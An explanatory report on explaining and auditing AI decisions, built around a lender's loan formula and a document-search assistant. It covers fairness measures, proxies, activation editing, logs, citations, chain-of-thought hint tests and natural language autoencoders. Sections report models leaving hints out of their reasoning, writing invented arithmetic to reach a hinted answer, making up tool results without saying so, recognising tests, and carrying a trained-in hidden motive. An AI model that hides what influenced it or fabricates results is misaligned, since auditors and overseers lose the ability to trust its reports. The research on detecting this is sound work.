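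A gap between small groups can also be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a 20-point gap in approval rates only about four times in 1,000. With 10 people in each, approving five from one group and three from the other gives the same ratio of 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

### Inputs that stand in for a group

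The loan model has no input for group membership, so there is no attribution to group to inspect. The model would also pass a matched-pair test, which changes only an applicant's group, while approving group Y at 0.6 times the rate of group X.

Group membership can still affect decisions through proxies, which are inputs that carry information about membership. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a US zip code for race, length of credit for age and university for gender. Comparing each input between the groups is the obvious way to check for proxies, but it fails in the lender's case.

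Suppose that applicants with the same two answers repay at the same rate whichever group they belong to. Only one breakdown then fits the figures:

| Applicant has | In X | In Y | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 30 | 30% |
| Exactly one factor | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| Both | 50 | 30 | 90% |

Half the people in X have a steady income, and half have a long credit history. The same is true in Y, so neither input alone helps predict a person's group. Using both inputs does help, because all 40 people with exactly one of these factors are in Y. Guessing "Y" for those 40 and "X" for everybody else would be right for 140 of the 200 people, or 70%, while guessing from either input alone would be right for half. A check for proxies should therefore try to predict group membership from all the inputs at once.

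SHAP makes the gap look trivial. In the interventional version, each input's average share is +1 point for people in X and −1 for people in Y. These numbers are correct, since the average score is 75 in X and 71 in Y. But the 4-point difference in average score corresponds to a difference of 20 percentage points in the approval rate, because approval depends on which side of the cut-off an applicant's score falls. An analyst who had seen only the attributions would probably not have investigated further.

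### Tracing the cause

Once the lender has measured the gap, explanations become much more useful. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe a method that attributes the gap itself to the inputs. It shuffles one input among the applicants, runs the model again, and sees how much of the gap disappears:

input's contribution = original gap − average gap after shuffling that input

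If the lender shuffles credit history among all 200 applicants, the model approves about 25 people in each group and the 20-point gap in approval rates disappears. Shuffling income has the same effect. This method therefore attributes all 20 points to each input, for a total of 40. The excess suggests that the gap comes from how the inputs combine.

The gap comes from a cut-off that only applicants with both factors can reach. The formula's 20-point bonus for having both looks like the cause, but without it those applicants would still score 80, which is enough, and every decision would stay the same. The lender can confirm this by moving the cut-off.

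| Cut-off | Approved in X | Approved in Y | Lower approval rate ÷ higher | Good borrowers approved, X and Y | Approved who repay, X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 75%, 45% | 90%, 90% |
| 70 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 75%, 65% | 90%, 78% |
| 60 | 50 | 70 | 0.71 | 75%, 85% | 90%, 73% |

A cut-off of 70 equalises approvals and narrows the gap for good borrowers to 10 points, but it adds 20 loans, 8 of which would fail, and ends predictive parity. With a cut-off of 60, X falls below the four-fifths threshold.

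Knowing the cause suggests a better remedy than either, which is to have a loan officer review the applications of the 40 people with exactly one factor. The ratio of 0.6 alone would not have identified these applications. If the officer could pick out 20 of these people, of whom 18 would repay, Y would have 50 approvals and 45 good loans, the same as X, and the two would be equal on all three measures.

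The formula can't show why so many people in Y have exactly one factor, so the lender would have to ask. They may have had breaks in employment, or they may have long credit histories abroad that a clerk entered as 0.

### What the literature claims for explanations

Researchers have often claimed that explanations do much more than this. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven types, including claims that explanations help people report unfairness, find its sources, reduce it and judge it. They found that the claims were often vague, relied on a notion of fairness without justifying it morally, or went beyond what the methods could do.

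One mistake they describe is to treat a low attribution for sex or race as a guarantee of equal outcomes. The loan model shows that a low attribution isn't sufficient, since group has no influence as an input and the approval rates still differ. It isn't necessary either. Deck and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where some applicants can afford to retake a standardised test and others can't. The same score may then mean different things in different groups, and a model that takes group into account could be fairer than one that ignores it, though the law might not allow this. Automatically removing any sensitive input with a high attribution could make such a model worse.

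They also reveal a kind of unfairness that approval rates don't measure, which is a difference in how much declined applicants must change to be approved. By this measure the lender's group X is worse off than Y, the reverse of their order by approval rate. Every declined applicant in X lacks both factors and needs two changes, while those in Y need 1.4 on average. Y's lower average doesn't mean the model treats Y better, because the average is low only because the model declines so many applicants in Y who need just one change.

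People can also create explanations that hide a bias, so an auditor should never accept an explanation as a substitute for comparing outcomes. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) likewise concludes that post-hoc methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs can't reliably certify it as fair.

### Whether explanations help people notice

In the most informative experiment on this question, Goyal and colleagues had 350 people predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a deliberately biased model that approved 40% of women and 60% of men. The profiles listed the applicant's gender for some participants and university for others. In the university version, the model was biased against women's colleges. Some participants saw a chart of how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction.

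The chart helped people recognise the bias when it showed gender, but not when the bias came indirectly through the university. In both cases, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who didn't. When the chart showed gender, they noticed the bias but followed the model anyway. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise unfair predictions.

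The researchers then told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths test, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. For the university bias, people who got both facts and the charts approved more women than before, and their decisions became fairer. People who got both facts but no charts rated the model as less fair, but their decisions didn't clearly improve. This is good evidence for measuring a gap first and explaining it afterwards. However, the researchers had assigned genders so that women in the data repaid late more often, so following the biased model made people's predictions more accurate. This might not be true with a real lender's data.

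The 2026 evidence is weaker. Daish and colleagues asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with both advice and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias, in varying order. On average, a participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates by 27 points alone, 17 with advice and 11 with the chart. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Participants were right roughly 60% of the time overall. Someone with that accuracy for both races would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues judged from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers wouldn't matter, but chance could account for nearly all of the improvement. The charts also showed random numbers, because there was no real model behind them, and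 participants rated the system with charts as the hardest to use.

Verheyden and colleagues gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard that displayed four fairness measures for a job-matching system. Forty-two of the 70 correctly named the worst-off group for a characteristic of their choice. People did better if they spent longer on the task but not if they understood the measures better, presumably because the dashboard showed the worst scores at a glance. Tracing the cause was harder. For that task, only ten people used the dashboard's dedicated page, which had a diagram of how the applicants' characteristics were related.

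Some people don't read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its researchers had wrongly assumed participants would read every explanation in detail. People who do read them may disagree about what the explanations show, because judgements of fairness depend partly on whether a person already objected to the use of a particular input (*Explaining Models*, 2019).

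### Bias inside language models

An auditor can test a language model for bias by changing the name on a résumé and seeing whether the answer changes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such tests can be too simple. When they gave models a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate, the differences between groups were close to zero. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

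The models' own explanations did not reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed, but it never mentioned either in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Removing names from the résumés would not have solved the problem, because models also responded to membership of a historically Black college's alumni network.

Karvonen and Marks then reduced the bias by editing the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. They did this for open models, whose internals anyone can change:

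1. Run the model on texts that differ in race or gender, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction *u* along which the groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
4. Whenever the model runs, move its activations *v* to that midpoint: *v′* = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

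For example, if one group's average position is 6 and the other's is 2, the edit moves every candidate to 4. It doesn't change anything the activations encode in other directions.

The edit cut the differences in interview rates to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. It also worked for the college affiliations, although the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial examples. The models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The results are impressive, but the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests covered only two racial groups and two genders. The tests also measured only whether a model treats matched résumés alike. If one group's real résumés were weaker because of earlier discrimination, its members would still get fewer interviews.

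*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) suggests that a model can pass an output test and still contain a signal that can change its decisions. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for names associated with Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with white-associated names, a difference of two applications. Yet the average difference between the activations for the two sets grew through almost all of the network's layers. When the researchers amplified that difference and added it to the middle layers, the model refused nearly all of the 32 applications with white-associated names in their sample that it had previously approved. Pushing in the opposite direction had much less effect. In a second model the asymmetry was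 reversed, and in a third the method didn't reliably change decisions.

This result gives an auditor a reason to test Gemma in more settings, as Karvonen and Marks did, before calling it fair. It doesn't show that Gemma discriminates in ordinary use, since the researchers had to strengthen the signal artificially. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) similarly found that models' representations of a user's expertise could differ between demographic groups even when tests of the models' answers detected no difference. Altering these representations changed hiring rates.

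Such a signal is easier to locate than to interpret. Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can label, and found no feature that stood for race. This is possibly because the information is spread over many features, as *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) describes for race and ethnicity in the models it examined. An auditor who found no feature labelled "race" could easily conclude that the model had no information about it. Yet adding the average difference between the two groups' activations was enough to reverse the model's decisions.

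## Explaining the answers of language models

Gartner's definition of explainable AI covers only the model, but its 2026 release also gives advice about individual answers. It tells companies to require "verifiable XAI tracing" for every high-impact use of generative AI, documenting the model's reasoning steps and the source data behind each output. The release doesn't define a reasoning step or explain how anyone would verify one. A vendor could therefore offer a log of the model's inputs and outputs, citations, the reasoning text the model writes, or measurements of the activity inside it, although these differ greatly in what they can prove.

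Suppose the lender gives its loan officers an assistant, made of a language model and a tool that searches the lender's documents. One officer types, "My applicant has 15 years of credit history abroad. I've told her it counts. Does it?" The search finds three documents:

- the 2026 lending policy, under which foreign credit history counts if a credit bureau in that country confirms it
- the 2023 lending policy, which the 2026 policy replaced, and under which foreign history doesn't count
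- a recent note to branches, which requires bureau reports to be less than 90 days old

The assistant first writes some reasoning: "The 2026 policy replaces the 2023 one, so foreign history counts. The branch note adds a time limit." It then answers, "Yes, if a credit bureau in that country confirms it. The report must be less than 90 days old." It cites the 2026 policy for the answer's first sentence and the branch note for the second.

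A language model assistant has given an officer the correct answer about an application, and an auditor wants to know whether it did so because of the policy or because the officer had already promised that answer to the applicant.

### Logs

The software around a model can record the model's version and settings and everything that passes in and out of the model: the officer's question, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the passages the search returned, each tool call and its result, and the answer. Ordinary code writes this record, so it stays accurate even if the model misdescribes its own work, as long as the model cannot edit it.

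For the policy question, the log would show that all three documents were in the prompt. The log is most useful when an answer is wrong. If the model had told the officer "No" and the log contained only the 2023 policy, the search tool would be at fault and nobody would need to study the model. The log should contain the passages, not just file names, because search tools often pass on fragments and someone may edit the file later.

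An auditor can test a log by running the same version of the model on the recorded input and comparing the answer with the original. This has to be done several times because a model's output is partly random. If none of the runs produces the original answer, the log is probably missing something.

The log can't prove that the model used the information it had. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Anyone reading the log could see that the answer hadn't come from the tool. If the tool had worked properly, the log would have contained a call, a result of 491 and an answer of 491,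 and an auditor would have had no reason to doubt that the tool had supplied the answer.

### Citations

A model can write citations the same way it writes the rest of its answer, or separate software can match each sentence to a passage afterwards. Neither method guarantees that the passage supports the sentence. Gartner analyst Pankaj Prasad calls for people to check that citations are accurate, which means reading the source.

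The checker should measure both the share of citations that support their sentences and the share of sentences that have support. The assistant's answer scores two out of two on both. If it had added "The report may be in any language" and cited the branch note, which doesn't mention languages, both scores would have fallen to two out of three. If it had added the same sentence without a citation, every citation would still be correct, but only two of the three sentences would have support. A vendor that advertises only the accuracy of its citations may be leaving out the sentences that have no citation.

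An accurate citation can also mislead. If the assistant had answered "No" and cited the 2023 policy, the passage would have fully supported the answer, but the policy was out of date.

Invented sources are easier to catch. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-8B clerical tasks, such as finding a citation or checking a status, that were impossible because a tool was broken. The model sometimes made up a result without disclosing it. Software can detect many such cases by comparing the answer with the log, since the model can't have just read a source that never entered the prompt.

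A passage can support an answer without being the reason the model gave it. The assistant could have answered "yes" because of the officer's promise and then cited a policy that happened to agree. In the ISO/IEC draft's terms, a checked citation is a justification but not necessarily a rationale. A justification may be enough for the loan officer, who can use it to check whether the applicant's history counts. The auditor should also care about the rationale, because an assistant that relies on officers' promises could give a wrong answer when the next promise is wrong.

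### Reasoning text and the hint experiment

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can affect the answer. An explanation the officer requests afterwards can't have affected that answer, although such explanations help somewhat in predicting a model's other answers.

The assistant's reasoning doesn't mention the officer's promise. The hint experiment tests whether a model can leave out something that influenced it:

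1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint and relies on it.

An early version appeared in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), where one of the cues was the order of the answer options. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. When the correct option in the example questions was always in the same position, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the real question. Cues of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the reordering.

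Anthropic ran the experiment on newer models in 2025. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In one case, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 through invented arithmetic, and an analysis of its internals showed that the written steps had little effect on the answer.

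These rates depend on a correction for chance, because models sometimes change their answers when asked twice. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with four options. After seeing the hint, it switches to the hinted option 30 times and to one of the other two options 10 times. The hint can't explain those 10 switches, which average 5 per option, so about 5 of the 30 switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. If the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 30 cases, the corrected rate is 10 out of 25, or 40%, instead of 10 out of 30, or 33%.

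In 2026 the safety group Redwood Research found a weakness in this correction. If the hint is correct, chance switches don't spread evenly over the options, because a model that got a question wrong the first time may get it right the second time without using the hint. The model then appears to have followed the hint and hidden it, so Anthropic's original rates may be somewhat too low.

### What the newest hint tests found

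Redwood repeated the experiment on thirty models. Several of Anthropic's system cards had described such tests as no longer workable, on the grounds that recent models had largely stopped following hints. Redwood found that all thirty still followed some incorrect hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did so when the prompt seemed to contain leaked grading code, and hardly ever when a user merely suggested an answer. (This is mildly reassuring about the officer's promise, if the assistant runs on that model.)

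Models mentioned incorrect hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points, or 19 after Redwood removed the questions that a model sometimes got right without help. So the reasoning was more informative when the hint had misled the model, which is when an auditor most needs it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had the worst combination of results, following incorrect hints relatively often and rarely mentioning them. However, the newest closed models, including these, show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning, so the hint may have appeared in the full text but not in the summary. A company that buys access to such a model should find out whether its "reasoning trace" contains the full text or a summary.

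Redwood could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1, which followed incorrect hints far less often in Redwood's tests. Its reasoning also seemed much more faithful, but this depended on which model judged it. Claude 3 Opus, an older judge, gave a result close to Anthropic's, while Claude Opus 4.8 found more acknowledgements of the hints in the same transcripts. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the report's human writer estimates about an 85% chance that the basic conclusions are all accurate. The exact percentages from any hint test therefore deserve less weight than the general finding that models sometimes leave out what influenced them.

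### Whether chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include everything relevant that influenced the answer. The hint experiments show failures of the third condition. To test the second, Barez and colleagues suggest replacing a step with its opposite. If the assistant still answered "yes" after someone changed its reasoning to "The 2023 policy replaces the 2026 one", its answer didn't depend on the original step.

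Models can also make a mistake in one step and correct it later without noting the correction. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 when adding up the sides. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

They also criticize other researchers, estimating that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They are fine with people reading chain of thought, but want them to stop treating it as sufficient without a further check.

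Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiment counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful ones. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network. Many chains of thought that failed the hint test, more than half in some models, passed other tests of faithfulness. Their objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, but it doesn't help the auditor, who needs to know whether the text would have mentioned one particular influence.

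METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a more useful reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), which compares chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model can use a simple hint without writing it down, but if the reasoning is too complicated to do without the scratchpad, some of it should appear there.

To test this, METR gave three models mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers that the models were very unlikely to guess, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that took several steps to solve. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't solve without writing down their reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

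METR set a lower standard than Anthropic had. A model would pass if it wrote out the calculation, even if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. But a second model, given only the problem, the reasoning and the answer, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

That error rate is excellent for an experiment but would create a lot of review work in a business. If 100 of 100,000 answers relied on something improper, the detector would catch about 99 of them and raise about 3,800 false alarms. Reviewers would have to read nearly 40 flagged answers to find each real case.

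The auditor can use METR's argument to judge how much an omission means. If the assistant had combined six rules to work out a deadline, its reasoning should contain traces of the calculation. Agreeing with an officer takes no calculation, so the absence of the promise from the text is weak evidence that the promise had no effect.

Models are also becoming able to do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tested models from 2025. Current models may not need to write out their reasoning to use clues that required it then, so METR's reassuring result could stop holding even if nobody has made models more deceptive.

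### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers can measure a model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network, instead of relying on the model's own explanation of its answer. To make these numbers easier to interpret, they often train a sparse autoencoder to express each layer's activations as a combination of a few features, or patterns, from a very large set. A person or another model labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature might, for example, respond to numbers ending in 91.

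An attribution graph connects the features that were active for one answer. Each box is a feature, and each arrow is an estimate of how strongly one feature influenced another or the output. Such graphs showed that Claude adds 36 and 59 differently from how it describes doing so. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku included a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which works more like looking up a remembered sum than like carrying the 1.

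The same technique gives a likely reason why the model answered 491 in the rigged-tool test, even though the log showed that the tool had returned 492. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. The final answer drew on both this earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on the earlier one.

To test a graph, researchers strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The method fails when the autoencoder has no feature for a concept that affected the output, or when a feature's label is wrong. It also requires access to the model's internals, so if the lender's assistant runs on a closed model, neither the lender nor its auditor can draw the graph. Only the developer could find out whether the officer's promise affected the answer more than the policy did.

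### Translating activity into text

Reading features takes expertise, so researchers have looked for ways to turn activations directly into sentences. The best-known tool is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced to general readers. It uses two further copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both for accurate reconstructions, measured as

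share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A pair that always predicted the average activation would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues achieved scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true, because the two copies could have developed a private code that looks like English. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

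The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

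NLAs also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Their descriptions repeatedly referred to the user's supposed native language, often before the text contained any hint of one. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

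Other uses are harder to verify. For example, nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test. Descriptions of activations referred to an evaluation on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers could only check whether the rate changed as expected, and it fell when they made the test scenarios more realistic.

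### Where the translations go wrong

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. One said that a text included the words "Wearing my white jacket" when it didn't. A reader can catch such errors by checking the text, but has no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

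They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased on other models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen's remedy is to train on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single one. Bazzani and Mossing got more accurate claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

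Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA's description reveals what caused a model's mistake, which is close to what the lender's auditor wants to know. They showed 30 questions to Qwen3-8B, each with a black square marking the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to check whether the square had caused the mistake. Another model then had to identify the cause from the NLA's description alone. Its performance improved early in training, then levelled off, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

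*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a much wider set of cases. The researchers collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find out what had caused it. They asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, and others could also use NLAs, sparse autoencoders or a related tool that answers questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

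In the lender's case, a description that mentioned "an officer seeking confirmation" would prove very little, because the officer's promise was in the prompt and a description of the prompt would naturally include it.

It may seem odd, given these results, that Anthropic uses such tools every day. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and already supports monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. (Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.)

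Monitoring a model is easier than explaining its answers, because a monitor only has to raise suspicion often enough to be useful. A person can then investigate by other means. In one of Anthropic's tests, automated auditors had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them. That improvement helps an investigator, who can pursue several leads and drop the bad ones, but an explanation that was right 15% of the time would be useless to a loan officer.

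### Changing the prompt and asking again

The auditor can answer the question about the officer's promise without seeing inside the model, by deleting the promise and asking again. Karvonen and colleagues did this systematically, collecting 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, the names of the two inputs to a short random-number function led the model Gemma-3-27B to misdescribe the function's range. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

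Sometimes a single edit isn't enough. The 2026 policy and the officer's promise both favour "yes", so the assistant might keep giving that answer when the auditor removes either one. The auditor should therefore try all four combinations. Suppose these are the numbers of "yes" answers out of 30:

| Documents in the prompt | With the officer's promise | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 30 | 30 |
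| 2026 policy removed | 20 | 2 |

In the top row, the promise makes no difference, and an auditor who looked only at that row would conclude that the assistant ignores such remarks. In the bottom row, the only policy left rules out foreign history, yet the assistant agrees with the officer two-thirds of the time. The assistant answered the original question correctly, but it would have given many officers the wrong answer if the search had missed the new policy. Neither the citations nor the reasoning text contained any sign of this.

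In these experiments, an edit may change more than the auditor intended, and the auditor will miss any cause they don't think to edit. The results also don't show how the model combined the documents with the promise. Cost is a smaller limitation. A full investigation of 5 to 15 edits cost Karvonen and colleagues about one or two dollars, which is too expensive for every answer a busy assistant gives but cheap for one that a customer disputes. The auditor also needs the exact prompt, passages and model version, so a lender that kept no log can't run the experiment.

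## Fitting an explanation to its audience

DARPA's programme found no explanation that suited every user, so someone has to decide which explanation each user gets. The auditor who investigated the lender's assistant, for example, needed counts from 120 test runs, while the loan officer who had asked it the question needed two sentences.

### Start from the reader's decision

People usually want an explanation because they have something to decide. Whoever writes it can work backwards from that decision:

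1. Name the reader. "The customer" is too vague if it covers both a first-time borrower and an experienced investor.
2. Write down the decision the reader faces.
3. Find out what the reader already knows, preferably by asking a few such people.
4. List what the reader can act on. An applicant can build up a credit history but can't move the cut-off.
5. Choose the facts that bear on the decision.
6. Choose a form, such as a letter, a line on a screen or a spreadsheet.
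7. Try the explanation on people like the reader and check whether they decide better with it.

For the loan model, the first five steps might produce this table. The operator is the person who uses the system at work, and the supervisor is the public official who oversees the bank.

| Reader | Decision | Facts that help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to fix | 24 of the model's 56 mistakes concern applicants with exactly one factor |
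| Operator (loan officer) | Whether to accept this recommendation | The score, the cut-off, and how often the model is wrong at that score |
| Auditor | Whether the lender's claims are true and its treatment of groups is acceptable | The formula, the records and the results by group |
| Executive | Whether to keep using the model, and how | It makes 8 bad loans and turns away 48 good customers for every 200 applicants |
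| Supervisor | Whether the bank has its model under control | Who answers for the model, how the bank tests it and who approves changes |
| Affected person | Whether to correct the record, challenge the decision, or change something and reapply | The reason, the data used, what would have led to approval, and whom to contact |

An explanation for developers is usually the easiest to produce because the software already generates it, so it is tempting to send everyone the same chart.

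### The ICO's six types of explanation

In its guidance, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes six types of explanation to choose from when deciding what to include. The table applies them to the loan refusal.

| Type | What it covers | For the applicant with only a steady income |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the system reached the decision | A short credit history |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and who can review a decision | The lending team's contact details and how long a review takes |
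| Data | What data went into the decision, and into training and testing | Two yes/no answers; a person chose the points, so there was no training data |
| Fairness | Steps taken against bias, and whether this person received equitable treatment | Approval rates by group |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Right for 72% of applicants overall, and 40% of those with exactly one factor |
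| Impact | How the organisation considers and monitors effects on people and society | Whether people it refuses end up with costlier loans elsewhere |

Each type of explanation can cover the process, meaning how the organisation designed and ran the system, or the outcome of one decision. For fairness, a process explanation might describe how the lender checks its data for bias. An outcome explanation would compare this applicant's treatment with that of similar people.

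The ICO doesn't expect every reader to get all six types of explanation. Which ones should come first depends on the decision, the person, the type of data and the setting. For a refused loan, rationale and responsibility are sensible first choices, because the applicant can use them to reapply or ask for a review. Someone whose phone app has classified a mole as harmless probably needs safety and performance first, because the urgent question is how often the app misses a cancer.

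The guidance sets out good practice and isn't a statutory code (ICO, *Part 2*), and its future is uncertain. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, its front page, says it is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. The ICO published separate draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026). The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected a statutory code on AI and automated decisions later that year. Anyone who plans to rely on the six types should first check whether that code has been published.

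### One refusal, three readers

Here is the same refusal, written for three people.

- To the applicant: "We declined your application because you have a short credit history. With a long credit history and the same steady income, you would have got the loan. If our record of your history is wrong, or you would like a person to review the decision, contact the lending team."
- To the loan officer: "Score 70, threshold 80. The model is least reliable at scores of 60 and 70. In our test it turned down all 40 people with those scores, and 24 of them would have repaid. Look for evidence that the form leaves out."
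- To the auditor: "Version 1.0. Score = 50 + 20*I* + 10*H* + 20*IH*, with approval at 80 or above. This applicant has *I* = 1 and *H* = 0. The model approves 50 of 100 applicants in group X and 30 of 100 in group Y. Among people who would repay, it approves 45 of 60 in X and 27 of 60 in Y. All 40 applicants with exactly one factor are in Y."

The three texts have few words in common, but all must be true of the same model. Anyone with the auditor's version can check the other two. Setting *H* to 1 gives a score of 100, so the applicant's letter is correct, and leaving it at 0 gives 70, the score in the officer's version. If the lender lowers the cut-off to 70, all three texts become false, which is a good reason to generate them from one record instead of having three departments write them separately.

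Tailoring an explanation to its audience may change which facts it includes and how much detail it gives, but it must not change the facts themselves. A lender that tells a rejected applicant "Your income is too low" breaks this rule if income was not a reason for the rejection, even if the message is kindly phrased.

### Leaving things out

A true statement can mislead by omission. An officer who saw the model's average accuracy of 72%, but not its 40% accuracy at this applicant's score, would trust the recommendation too much. A workable test for including a fact is whether it would change what the reader does.

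The letter to the applicant doesn't easily pass this test, because it leaves out that most people with the same score would have repaid. Knowing this would give the applicant a strong reason to ask for a review, and the lender has an obvious motive for not mentioning it. The offer of a review helps, but an honest lender would add that the model is often wrong in cases like this one, or would have a person review all such cases before refusing them.

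The auditor's version is the most complete of the three, but the lender shouldn't send it to everyone. Most applicants couldn't follow it, so for them it would be accurate in NIST's sense without being meaningful. More detail can also do harm, as the eight-feature formula did in the apartment-price experiments. In its 2026 draft, the ICO tells organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works", Inside Privacy reports.

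A short explanation can therefore serve its purpose better than a full one, as well as being easier to read. The sentence about credit history gives the loan applicant everything they need to work out how to get the loan next time, and the arithmetic behind it would not help them do that.

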